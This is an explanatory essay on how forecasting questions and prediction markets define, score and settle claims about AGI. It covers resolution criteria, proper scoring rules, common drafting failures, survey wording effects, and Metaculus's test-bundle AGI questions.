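# How forecasting questions define and settle claims about AGI and societal disruption

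## What a forecast about AGI needs before it can be settled

A forecasting question is a question about the future with a written rule for deciding its answer. Forecasters give a probability or a date, and once the evidence is in, somebody applies the rule and scores the forecasts or pays out on them. Questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI system as intelligent as a human being, are harder to settle than most because people who look at the same system disagree about whether it qualifies. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). The researchers Toby Walsh and Rebecca Johnson disputed the claim in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).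 At the time, the prediction market Polymarket had a contract open on whether OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of the year.

The two camps may never agree, but the contract has to pay one side or the other. The terms its writer set beforehand determine whether it can do so without a dispute.

### The parts of a question

To settle whether AGI will arrive by 2030, forecasters first have to turn the question into something checkable, which they call operationalisation. The question needs an event, such as a single AI system doing the work of remote office staff. The event needs a threshold, such as completing at least 90% of the tasks in a named collection as well as the median employee does. It also needs a deadline. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, written for the forecasting platform's moderators, calls for an absolute date because a reader ten years later may struggle with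 "after the opening of this question".

The question also needs a source of evidence, and the writer has to decide whether the question is about that source or about the world. "When will the WHO announce that the pandemic has ended?" is a question about the WHO. "Will 2021 be the hottest year on record according to NASA?" is a question about temperature, and NASA is just a convenient source for the measurement. Metaculus assumes a question is about the world unless its writer stresses the source. The same distinction separates "Will OpenAI announce AGI?" from "Will OpenAI have AGI?"

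The Polymarket contract depends on whether OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* reproduces the rules, which name official information from OpenAI as the primary source but also accept "a consensus of credible reporting". ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, a page that compares market rules, classifies the contract as having several sources and no rule for settling disagreements between them. Official information and credible reporting have conflicted before, in a market on Venezuela's presidential election that drew more than $6 million in trades. a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail* describes how the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud.

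A resolver, which can be a person, a panel, an exchange or a procedure, must then apply the rule. On Metaculus, only the site's administrators may resolve a public question, though the site assigns some important ones to a named council. Polymarket's contract goes to UMA's "optimistic oracle", a procedure in which a proposed answer stands unless someone disputes it. The resolver's time is also a constraint. Under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, moderators reject a question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to settle, unless it is important enough to deserve the effort. The office-work question above would fail that test unless an outside body ran the tasks and published the result.

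Two further parts are a fallback in case the source disappears and a statement of the grounds for annulling, or cancelling, the question. If the question's author doesn't specify a fallback, Metaculus administrators try to replace a defunct source with a functional equivalent. An author who doesn't want that can write that the question will resolve as ambiguous instead. Since April 2023, Metaculus has distinguished between "ambiguous" and "annulled" questions, though forecasters get no score for either. A question is ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, for instance if two laboratories report opposite results on the same system. It is annulled when the facts are clear but the question is flawed, for instance if the named task collection comes out in a new, harder edition and the criteria don't cover new editions.

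A forecasting question also needs a way to resolve NO. "Has any laboratory secretly built AGI?" could resolve YES if documents leaked, but the absence of leaks wouldn't prove that no laboratory had built it, so the question would realistically either resolve YES or be annulled. Metaculus warns that such a question is biased from the start and gives forecasters bad incentives.

Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a contract for reasons of fairness. If two careful readers interpret a question in different but reasonable ways, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own, and the average of their forecasts won't answer either version of the question. The guidelines include a test, which they credit to the political scientist Philip Tetlock, of whether a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively if the criteria came true. They give "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied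 by its human creators?" as an example of a question that does poorly on this test, since a clairvoyant who saw everything the system did would still have to ask what counts as a goal.

### Where people ask, and what they earn

People put AGI questions to three kinds of groups. Participants on forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open submit probabilities and earn scores, and sometimes a share of a prize pool. Traders on prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi buy and sell contracts for money. Researchers also survey chosen panels of experts for their opinions.

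The platforms mostly reward people for beating each other. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* gives the Relative Brier Score as the platform's main measure of accuracy, and its leaderboards rank forecasters by how much more accurate they were than the crowd. Metaculus publishes a Peer score, the average difference between one person's score and everyone else's. Its tournaments divide prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's summed Peer scores, according to its *Scores FAQ*. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes how a forecaster could exploit relative rewards by opening puppet accounts and having them forecast badly on questions she has answered herself, which improves her relative standing but makes the platform's collective forecast worse.

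Timing matters more for AGI than for most subjects. Metaculus averages a score over a question's planned life and enters zeros for the remaining time if the question resolves early. If "AGI before 2040" opened in 2020 and resolved YES in 2025, a forecaster who was right would get only a quarter of the possible credit. The Scores FAQ justifies this with the example of a moon-landing question, which can resolve before its deadline only if the answer is YES. Without the zeros, a forecaster could improve their score by predicting nearly 100% at the start and a low number near the end.

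Prediction markets reward forecasters with trading profits. If a YES share costs 20 cents and will pay a dollar, a trader who puts the chance at 30% expects to make 10 cents on it. But the money stays tied up until the contract settles or the trader sells the share, and *Scoring Rules*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, notes that rewarding forecasters with profit discourages forecasting on long-term questions. Trading volumes suggest that traders prefer questions that settle sooner. Drew reported in *When Will We Reach AGI* that bets on the latest OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million in a week, while Struct shows a total volume of about $78,000 for the AGI contract.

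Surveys usually don't pay respondents for being right. A respondent who gives a date in 2050 will probably never be scored on it, so the incentive is professional pride, and the researcher relies on the panel's knowledge and candour. But surveys can reach people who would never open a trading account.

### Two scoring rules

Let *q* be the probability that a forecaster reports for YES, and let *Y* be 1 if the question resolves YES and 0 if it resolves NO. The two common scores are the Brier score, (*Y* − *q*)², and the logarithmic score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. This is −ln *q* after a YES and −ln(1 − *q*) after a NO. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, gives both formulas in this form, where lower is better. Metaculus reverses the sign of the logarithmic score, so higher is better.

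A forecaster who believes that an AGI question has a 10% chance of resolving YES could report 10%, but she could also report 2% to look hard-headed or 30% to look far-sighted.

| Reported probability | Brier if NO | Brier if YES | Brier she should expect | Log loss if NO | Log loss if YES | Log loss she should expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0004 | 0.9604 | 0.096 | 0.020 | 3.912 | 0.409 |
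| 10% | 0.0100 | 0.8100 | 0.090 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.325 |
| 30% | 0.0900 | 0.4900 | 0.130 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.441 |

Both rules are called "proper" because a forecaster minimizes her expected loss by reporting her true belief. Under the Brier score, if she believes the probability is *p* and reports *q*, her expected loss is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which equals *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². She cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when *q* = *p*.

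The logarithmic rule penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If AGI arrives, a forecaster who said 2% has a Brier score about a fifth worse than one who said 10%, but a logarithmic loss 70% worse. Metaculus prefers the logarithmic rule for this reason, since it wants to forecast consequential events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%. By the Scores FAQ's figures, moving from 99% to 99.9% raises a forecaster's score by 0.009 if she is right and lowers it by 2.3 if she is wrong.

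Anyone comparing published Brier scores should also check that they use the same scale. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25, as University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* shows. Some sources add the squared errors for YES and NO, which doubles every score, as scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* explains. On that scale, the same forecaster scores 0.5.

### How technical questions fail

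A proper score cannot fix a badly written question. In 2019 the company Parallel, working under the name Parallel Forecast, released *The AI Forecasting Dictionary*, an open set of definitions for people who write questions about AI. The aim was to do the hard drafting once. A writer uses a term from the Dictionary and tags it with the version number, so that forecasters know which definition applies even if a later edition changes it. For instance, the Dictionary counts a job as "automatable" once a machine can outperform a median-skilled employee with up to six months' training, at no more than 10,000 times that employee's cost. Its home page still gives v0.3.0 as the latest release. Parallel's accompanying *Best practices for question writing* lists six ways that questions fail, and has probably aged better than the definitions. The AGI examples below are invented.

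A forecasting question is ambiguous when it uses a term with several meanings, and Parallel's first example of such a term is "AGI". The question "Will an AI be smarter than humans by 2030?" is also ambiguous. In Information Age, Johnson responded to one of OpenAI's definitions by asking which humans, and smarter at what. Plainer words can cause the same problem. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a cultured-meat dish for under $100 by the end of 2021. The two bettors needed an arbiter because "regularly", "sells" and "restaurant" were all open to argument.

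A question is underspecified when its resolution criteria don't cover a possible outcome. For example, a question might resolve YES "if an independent study finds that an AI system does office work better than the median employee". If a study then finds that the system is better at bookkeeping but worse at procurement, the criteria don't tell the resolver which answer to give, even though each word in them is clear enough.

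A resolution is spurious when it fits a question's wording but not its purpose. Parallel's example is a question about loss of life in the South China Sea that was meant to track political conflict but could be settled by a battleship accidentally running over a fishing boat. Similarly, a hypothetical AGI question, "Will an AI system hold a full-time job for a year?", could resolve YES because a firm put its scheduling software on the payroll as a publicity stunt.

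A question has a trivial pathway when its answer depends on something uninteresting and unrelated to what the question is meant to measure. Parallel notes that a question about superhuman play at the video game *Angry Birds* depended almost entirely on whether anyone with money wanted to try. "Will an AI pass a two-day interrogation by 50 professors before 2030?" has the same weakness, because the most likely reason for a NO is that nobody organizes the interrogation.

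A forecasting question with a badly chosen threshold measures nothing of interest, a flaw Parallel calls failed parameter tuning. Suppose the question defines AGI as a perfect score on a 1,000-question exam. One error in the answer key would prevent it from ever resolving YES, whereas a threshold of 950 correct answers would leave some uncertainty to forecast.

Some questions give forecasters a reason not to answer truthfully. Parallel's example is the end of the world, where a forecaster loses nothing by giving the lowest probability the platform allows, because nobody will be there to collect if she is wrong. Less extreme questions about AGI can have the same problem. A market on "Will AGI have made money worthless by 2035?" would pay winning YES traders in worthless money, so even a trader who thinks YES is likely should sell.

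### The event and its settlement

Most of these failures can make the answer that the resolver enters differ from what actually happened with the thing people care about. Because scores and payouts depend only on that answer, a proper scoring rule rewards a forecaster for reporting her honest probability that the question will resolve YES, which may be quite different from her probability of AGI.

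The size of the gap follows from elementary probability. Let *p* be the probability that the event happens, *s* the chance that a real event settles as YES, and *f* the chance that a non-event does. YES can come about in two ways that exclude each other. Either the event happens and the resolver recognises it, with probability *p* × *s*, or it does not happen and the question resolves YES anyway, with probability (1 − *p*) × *f*. Adding them gives

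P(YES) = *p*·*s* + (1 − *p*)·*f*

If *p* = 0.10, *s* = 0.80 and *f* = 0.15, the first term is 0.08, the second is 0.135, and the sum is 0.215. A market can therefore trade at 21.5% with no one making a mistake, even if everyone in it puts the chance of AGI at 10%. Nearly two-thirds of that price comes from the chance that the contract pays out without AGI having arrived.

a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of a venture investor, describes prices in badly settled markets as a "murky mix" of the two things, and its cases give both error rates some substance. A market on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit, with over $200 million in bets, flipped from YES to NO after a dispute, although the BBC and others had described his outfit as a suit. Anyone who agrees with the BBC will count that as a loss in *s*. In another market, on territorial control in Ukraine, someone allegedly edited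 the online map that served as the source, which is how *f* rises above zero. These are disputes that made the news, so they cannot tell us how often either error occurs.

When an event is unlikely, false positives affect a question's price much more than false negatives do. In the example, raising *s* from 0.80 to 1 moves the price only from 21.5% to 23.5%, while cutting *f* from 0.15 to 0.05 lowers it from 21.5% to 12.5%. This is because *f* applies to the 90% of worlds without AGI and *s* only to the 10% with it. A writer with limited time to work on a question about an unlikely event should therefore spend it on ruling out false positives.

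If *s* is larger than *f*, someone reading a price can solve the identity for the belief behind it, *p* = (P(YES) − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). But nobody publishes *s* and *f*. If *s* is 0.80, a price of 21.5% is consistent with a belief of 27% when false positives are impossible and a belief of zero when *f* is 21.5%.

A forecaster who gets no score on an annulled question should ignore the cases in which it is annulled. Suppose half of all arrivals of AGI would lead to a dispute that can't be resolved and an annulment, and no non-arrivals would. The 10% belief that AGI will arrive then falls to about 5.3% among the remaining cases. If *s* and *f* are the same as before in those cases, the forecast falls to about 18.4%. An annulment clause that looks neutral can therefore lower the forecast, because the arrival of AGI is the event most likely to cause the dispute.

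All three quantities also depend on what the reader means by the event. Two readers can agree on a contract's wording and on how likely it is to pay out, yet assign it quite different values of *p*, *s* and *f* if one thinks Astra already qualifies and the other thinks it falls far short.

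## Choosing which event to ask about

Two forecasters who disagree about AGI may have different events in mind. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight definitions of AGI in common use and distinguishes three stages that a forecast might target. First, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then people use it widely. Finally, its effects show up in productivity, labour markets or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

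### The candidate events

A test result is the easiest event to settle because the resolver only has to read it. Some Metaculus questions require a system to pass several named tests, and Hendrycks and colleagues have built a battery that scores AI systems on ten areas of human cognition. But a system could pass every test and still be unable to do a job that the tests don't cover.

Other definitions compare machines with human workers. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", which, as Sarma and colleagues point out, leaves open which tasks count and how many of them make "most". Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed researchers in 2012 and 2013 about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). Their questionnaire, reprinted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, defines it as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical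 human". The research group AI Impacts later used the same name for a stricter standard, which is met when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues confuse the two definitions when they attach Müller and Bostrom's wording to AI Impacts' figures. AI Impacts also asks about "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

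Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, describes AGI on a scale. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that his "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework also has an autonomy axis, since a system might do excellent work and still need a person to choose its methods. A drafter who uses a scale has to name the level the question is about.

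Some forecasters care most about the automation of AI research, because AI systems that improve AI could speed up everything that follows. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines two milestones for this automation by what a company would rather give up. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI for which the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's "Superhuman AI Researcher" arrives roughly when a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without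 AI. These definitions measure how valuable the AI is to the people who know it best, but no company will ever face the choice, so whoever resolves the question would have to guess what the company would have done.

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" by its effect on the world, as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Later forecasters often substitute a threshold of economic growth. Such a change is probably closest to what most people worry about or hope for, but whether it happens depends on more than what the AI can do. Suppose this year's systems would take ten years to transform the economy if all progress stopped, and next year's would take one. It's unclear which would count as transformative, and new laws could delay the change without making either system less capable.

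A company's declaration of AGI has a clear date but provides little information about the system. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) quotes Brockman as saying, some months before his September statement, that he was "basically 70 to 80% there". It also reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said AGI had been achieved, by which he meant an agent that could create a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%.

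### Forecasts from the same autumn

Forecasts made in October and November 2026 show some of the spread. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports the view of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) updates the AI Futures Project's forecast, and the newsletter writer thezvi responded to it in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

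| Date | Respondents | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1–9 | 103 researchers (Playtech) | AGI: does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training | 22.3% say it already exists, 24.3% within two years, 19.4% in three to five |
| October 1–9 | The same poll | Superintelligence: far exceeds the best human experts in a wide range of fields | 5.9% say it already exists, 20.6% in six to ten years |
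| October | Hassabis (Free Press Journal) | AGI: the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years |
| November 10 | AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, with no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| November 18 | thezvi | An AI that can fully automate AI research | Under 50% in 2027 |

Most of these rows differ in both the event and the people answering, so we can't tell from the table how much of the spread comes from the definitions. The two rows from the Cybernews poll come closest to isolating the effect of the definition, because both are from the same survey. The share who said the AI described already existed fell from 22.3% to 5.9% when the comparison changed from a well-trained person to the best experts. The forecasters in the last two rows disagree even though they were asked about nearly the same event, so better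 wording wouldn't remove the dispute.

In a single interview, Legg put a 50% chance on minimal AGI by 2028 and said he expected full AGI three to six years after that. Both forecasts come from the same person, so differences between forecasters can't explain the gap. For Legg at least, the choice of definition changes the date by several years.

Hassabis has kept using the term AGI while changing his forecast of when it will arrive. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, compares his January estimate at Davos of five to ten years with his later estimate at Stanford of 2030 "plus or minus a year". The Davos definition required physical skill and the creativity of an Einstein or a Mozart. By October his estimate was two to three years, and the definition that Free Press Journal reports covers only cognition, so some of the change may reflect a narrower definition. Tom's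 Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Hassabis has acknowledged using some urgent language to get governments, economists and the public to take the technology more seriously.

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast but kept the same definition of the event, so we can attribute the change to evidence. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and by November he and all his co-authors thought 2027 was likely. Between those dates, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate.

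### Two wordings in one survey

The cleanest evidence on wording comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers that 2,778 researchers, all published at one of six leading venues, gave that October. The survey assigned people to topics at random, and 1,714 answered about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) while 774 answered about full automation of labour. Because the assignment was random, the difference between the two groups' answers is unlikely to come from who was in them.

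The two questions had almost the same wording, but the one on HLMI covered every task and the one on full automation of labour covered every occupation. Both required machines to be better and cheaper than human workers, excluded work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". The combined forecast for HLMI reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. For full automation of labour, it reached 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116.

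This is odd because a machine that could do every task should also be able to do every job. If HLMI implies full automation, then full automation by any given year must be at least as likely as HLMI by that year. Suppose a market priced HLMI by 2047 at 50 cents and full automation by 2047 at 20 cents. A trader could buy NO on HLMI and YES on full automation for 70 cents in total. The YES share would pay a dollar if HLMI arrived by 2047, and the NO share would pay a dollar if it didn't, so she would make at least 30 cents.

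Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what caused the gap. It could be a framing effect, or respondents might not see tasks and occupations as so closely connected. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". That could hardly explain a 69-year gap unless respondents considered such a disruption very likely. Respondents in the other group first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Thinking about the hardest job to automate just before the main question could well have led them to give later dates, but nobody answered that question without doing this exercise first, so the survey can't show how much it mattered.

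Sarma and colleagues write that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, which suggests another explanation. But the question told respondents to ignore adoption, although some may have considered it anyway.

The method of combining answers may also widen the gap. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to the three probability-year pairs that each respondent gave, then averaged the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%, which may be far from the middle respondent's date. If 40% of respondents gave an event no chance this century, the other 60% would have to give it an average chance of 83% for the combined forecast to reach 50%. A large group of sceptics can therefore delay the 50% date by decades while hardly moving the 10% date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both the fitting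 and the averaging require judgement.

Even the format of the answer affects the forecast. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, while the other half received fixed years and supplied the probabilities. Both groups saw the same definition of HLMI, but the first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34.

AI Impacts collected answers for a fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 email addresses, got 2,052 responses, and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The gap had narrowed but was still large.

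| Survey round | HLMI, 50% | Full automation of labour, 50% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The first three rows follow Grace and colleagues, and Portfolio gives 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 round. The paper on the new round says the reason for the gap is unclear. It also says researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey draws its sample. The answers were nearly two years old when they were published, so the difference between them and the autumn 2026 forecasts reflects two years of AI progress as well as differences in definition.

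### What the drafter has to decide

A question writer has to decide whether the chosen event must actually happen or only be possible. Grace and colleagues call a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to. This definition suits a survey, since respondents don't have to guess at business plans or regulation, but it works badly for a scored question because the resolver would have to establish what a laboratory could have done. Deployment leaves records, but it may come long after a task becomes feasible. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that productivity gains across American manufacturing lagged the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades, although they also note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Requiring a public demonstration is a reasonable compromise, though it would miss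 a system that its developer keeps secret.

The next decision is whether to limit cost. AI Impacts requires machines to be cheaper than workers, whereas Parallel's Dictionary allows them to cost 10,000 times as much. For an employee who costs $40 an hour, that's $400,000 an hour. A loose limit helps show when a capability first exists, while a tight one helps show when employers have a reason to switch. But a tight limit needs a reliable price, and a company may sell its system at a loss, so the criteria should specify whether the limit applies to the customer's price or the system's running cost.

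Physical work can also determine when a question resolves. *AI Impacts Survey*, by thezvi, calls "every task" a very high bar, partly because it isn't limited to intellectual tasks. The milestones in the 2023 survey included folding laundry and installing the wiring in a house. A question about the whole labour market should include such work. In a question about AI research, including it would make the answer depend needlessly on robotics.

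Drafters also have to choose which humans to compare the system with. Müller and Bostrom chose a typical human, while Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test", which involves training a system on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. A high standard makes a false positive less likely, but leaves few people to compare the system with. An average is easier to measure, provided the drafter says whose average it is. The average adult can't perform surgery, so outperforming that adult means little, while outperforming the average surgeon would be impressive.

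A drafter also has to specify whether one system must do everything. Under AI Impacts' definition of full automation, a different machine could do each occupation, which makes sense if the question is about jobs. Legg's minimal AGI is a single agent, which fits the "general" in AGI better and prevents a resolver from resolving YES by combining the best results of a dozen specialised products. If the question requires a single system, the drafter needs to define what counts as one, such as whether it includes a product that passes requests to several models behind one interface.

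Some forecasts assume that progress continues undisturbed. AI Impacts excludes major disruption to science from the HLMI question, and the AI Futures Project excludes a substantial deliberate slowdown. These conditions isolate the forecaster's view of the technology, but planners need a probability that accounts for possible wars and pauses. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of the event without a slowdown, a 10% chance with one, and a 30% chance of a slowdown. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45%. Reporting only the 60% would mislead anyone who missed the condition. If the question is scored, the drafter would also have to define a slowdown clearly enough for the resolver to know when to annul the question.

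### Narrower milestones and question indexes

Some forecasters prefer to avoid the word AGI and ask about particular capabilities. "General" describes the breadth of a system's abilities, but people are usually concerned about something specific it can do. The most important events may also happen before AI meets the more demanding definitions of AGI. One reader of the AI Impacts announcement of the 2023 survey objected that AI could kill everyone before anybody observed HLMI or full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues argue more mildly that dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and persuasion may come before AGI under any definition. They suggest that governments reassess their plans when AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own, or when AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Milestones like the first are easier to check than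 AGI, and questions about them may resolve sooner, so we can find out earlier which forecasters were accurate.

A minister or investor deciding whether to retrain a workforce or build a power station wants an overall forecast. If she gets a dozen separate probabilities instead, she has to combine them herself, which is hard even for specialists. For example, the original AI Futures model used METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete to predict the Automated Coder milestone. Lifland and colleagues concede that it's unclear what task length corresponds to that milestone, or whether any finite length does.

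Metaculus has tried to meet this demand with indexes, which combine many small questions into one number between −100 and 100. The author of an index chooses the questions, gives each a weight for how informative it is, and decides whether a YES should move the index up or down. The index is the weighted average of the forecasts. One formula that fits this description is

Index = 100 × Σ *wᵢdᵢ*(2*pᵢ* − 1) / Σ *wᵢ*

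where *pᵢ* is the probability of YES on question *i*, *wᵢ* is its weight, and *dᵢ* is 1 if a YES is good news and −1 if it's bad. Take two good-news questions with weights of 3 and probabilities of 40% and 70%, and a bad-news question with a weight of 2 and a probability of 60%. The index is 100 × (−0.6 + 1.2 − 0.4) / 8, or 2.5.

The flagship AGI Readiness Index grew out of a workshop at The Curve conference. Metaculus told participants to assume that AGI arrives in 2030 and asked which three questions they would put to an oracle about the world just before AGI arrived. Participants discussed and narrowed down the candidates, then each had ten points to distribute, which left eight questions. Two tied for first place, one about legislation requiring companies to follow their own safety policies, accept outside audits and be transparent, and the other about a public list of AI safety incidents.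 Metaculus says it hopes people will disagree with the weights.

An index can be built without defining readiness, and each question in it can still resolve under ordinary rules. The vagueness is then in the choice of questions and weights, which readers can see and dispute. But a single number doesn't show how the questions' outcomes are related. Two equally weighted questions at 50% give an index of zero, whether they always resolve the same way, so that the index ends at 100 or −100, or always resolve in opposite ways, so that it stays at zero. Someone preparing for the worst case would want to know which. The index also doesn't forecast when AGI will arrive, since the workshop assumed the date and left each participant to decide what AGI meant.

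## Criteria built from tests and benchmarks

People who want a date for AGI often quote two other Metaculus questions, numbers 3479 and 5121. Each is a test bundle that defines the event as a single system passing four named tests. In late October 2026, both questions were still open, with about 1,800 forecasters on the first and 1,900 on the second.

### The weaker question

Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* is an early version of question 3479. The site later toned down the title, and the question became Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), by a user named Anthony. The early version describes its four tests as easy for a typical college-educated person:

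- The system must reliably pass a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to both. The test must be of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
- It must score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as Winogrande. A typical problem is to say what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big."
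- It must match the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. That was a score of 600 in 2016. The system may see only images of the exam pages, and its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams.
- It must learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

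A single "unified" system has to do all four. For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or identify objects while it plays the game. This is meant to rule out a product assembled from specialised parts.

The question can resolve through a direct demonstration or through a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the criteria. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing vote on it. The resolution date is the day someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, so it can be earlier than the ruling.

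A developer's general claim to have built AGI isn't enough to resolve the question. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes Brockman as saying that people may later date the creation of AGI to "about this model", meaning Astra. He would have had to say that Astra satisfies the four criteria.

### Has AI passed three of the four tests?

In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, posted that AI had met three of the four criteria, leaving only the Atari game. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT.

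Even if each entry in the tally were correct, the results come from three different systems, and the question requires one system to achieve them all. A newer model could probably match all three results, but somebody would have to run the tests on it.

The Winograd entry wrongly credits GPT-3 with meeting the criterion, which a later model met. According to OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the model's best scores were 77.7% on Winogrande and just under 90% on the older Winograd set. GPT-4 later reached 87.5% on Winogrande, and Google reported 90.9% for PaLM 2 in 2023.

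OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the SAT's math section, around the 89th percentile. That is well above the threshold, but OpenAI gave the model the questions as text and added images only where a question needed them. This is easy to fix because current models can read a photographed page. The limit of ten SAT exams in the training data is harder to verify because OpenAI hasn't published what it trained GPT-4 on. A lenient resolver would ignore this problem, but a strict one might never be able to confirm that any leading commercial model qualifies.

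The Turing test claim probably rests on a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. Their judges, who were students and paid online participants, talked to a person and a machine for five minutes and then chose which was human. They chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a persona, well above the roughly 50% expected of a perfect imitation. But Metaculus' administrators have said they interpret the Loebner criterion as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because judges in past contests asked the chatbots Winograd-type questions.

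The Loebner Prize last ran in 2019 and never awarded its silver medal, which was for a program that judges couldn't distinguish from a human in a text conversation. Because the contest no longer runs, whoever resolves the question has to decide what counts as an equivalent contest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Loebner criterion is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one.

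One of Mollick's three entries is right about the criterion but wrong about the system, another depends on training data that outsiders can't inspect, and the third is doubtful.

### The Atari game

*Montezuma's Revenge* was once a standard challenge in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, because the player has to do many things correctly before scoring any points. The question's limit of 100 hours of play makes the game harder. That is 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second, while researchers training Atari agents have commonly allowed 200 million, or about 926 hours. Go-Explore, an algorithm developed at Uber, cleared the game's first level in 2019, but it used far more play than the question allows and couldn't do anything like the other three tests.

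Large language models have since become the main approach to building general systems, and their developers have little reason to return to a 1984 video game. The closest attempts have come from amateurs. In *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blogger tested Operator, OpenAI's early computer-use agent, and concluded that it satisfied the Atari criterion "per its original intention". The evidence for this conclusion is thin. Operator had trouble seeing the screen, so the blogger built a simplified platform game for it. Operator got stuck on a ladder and finished only after the blogger explained several times what was going wrong.

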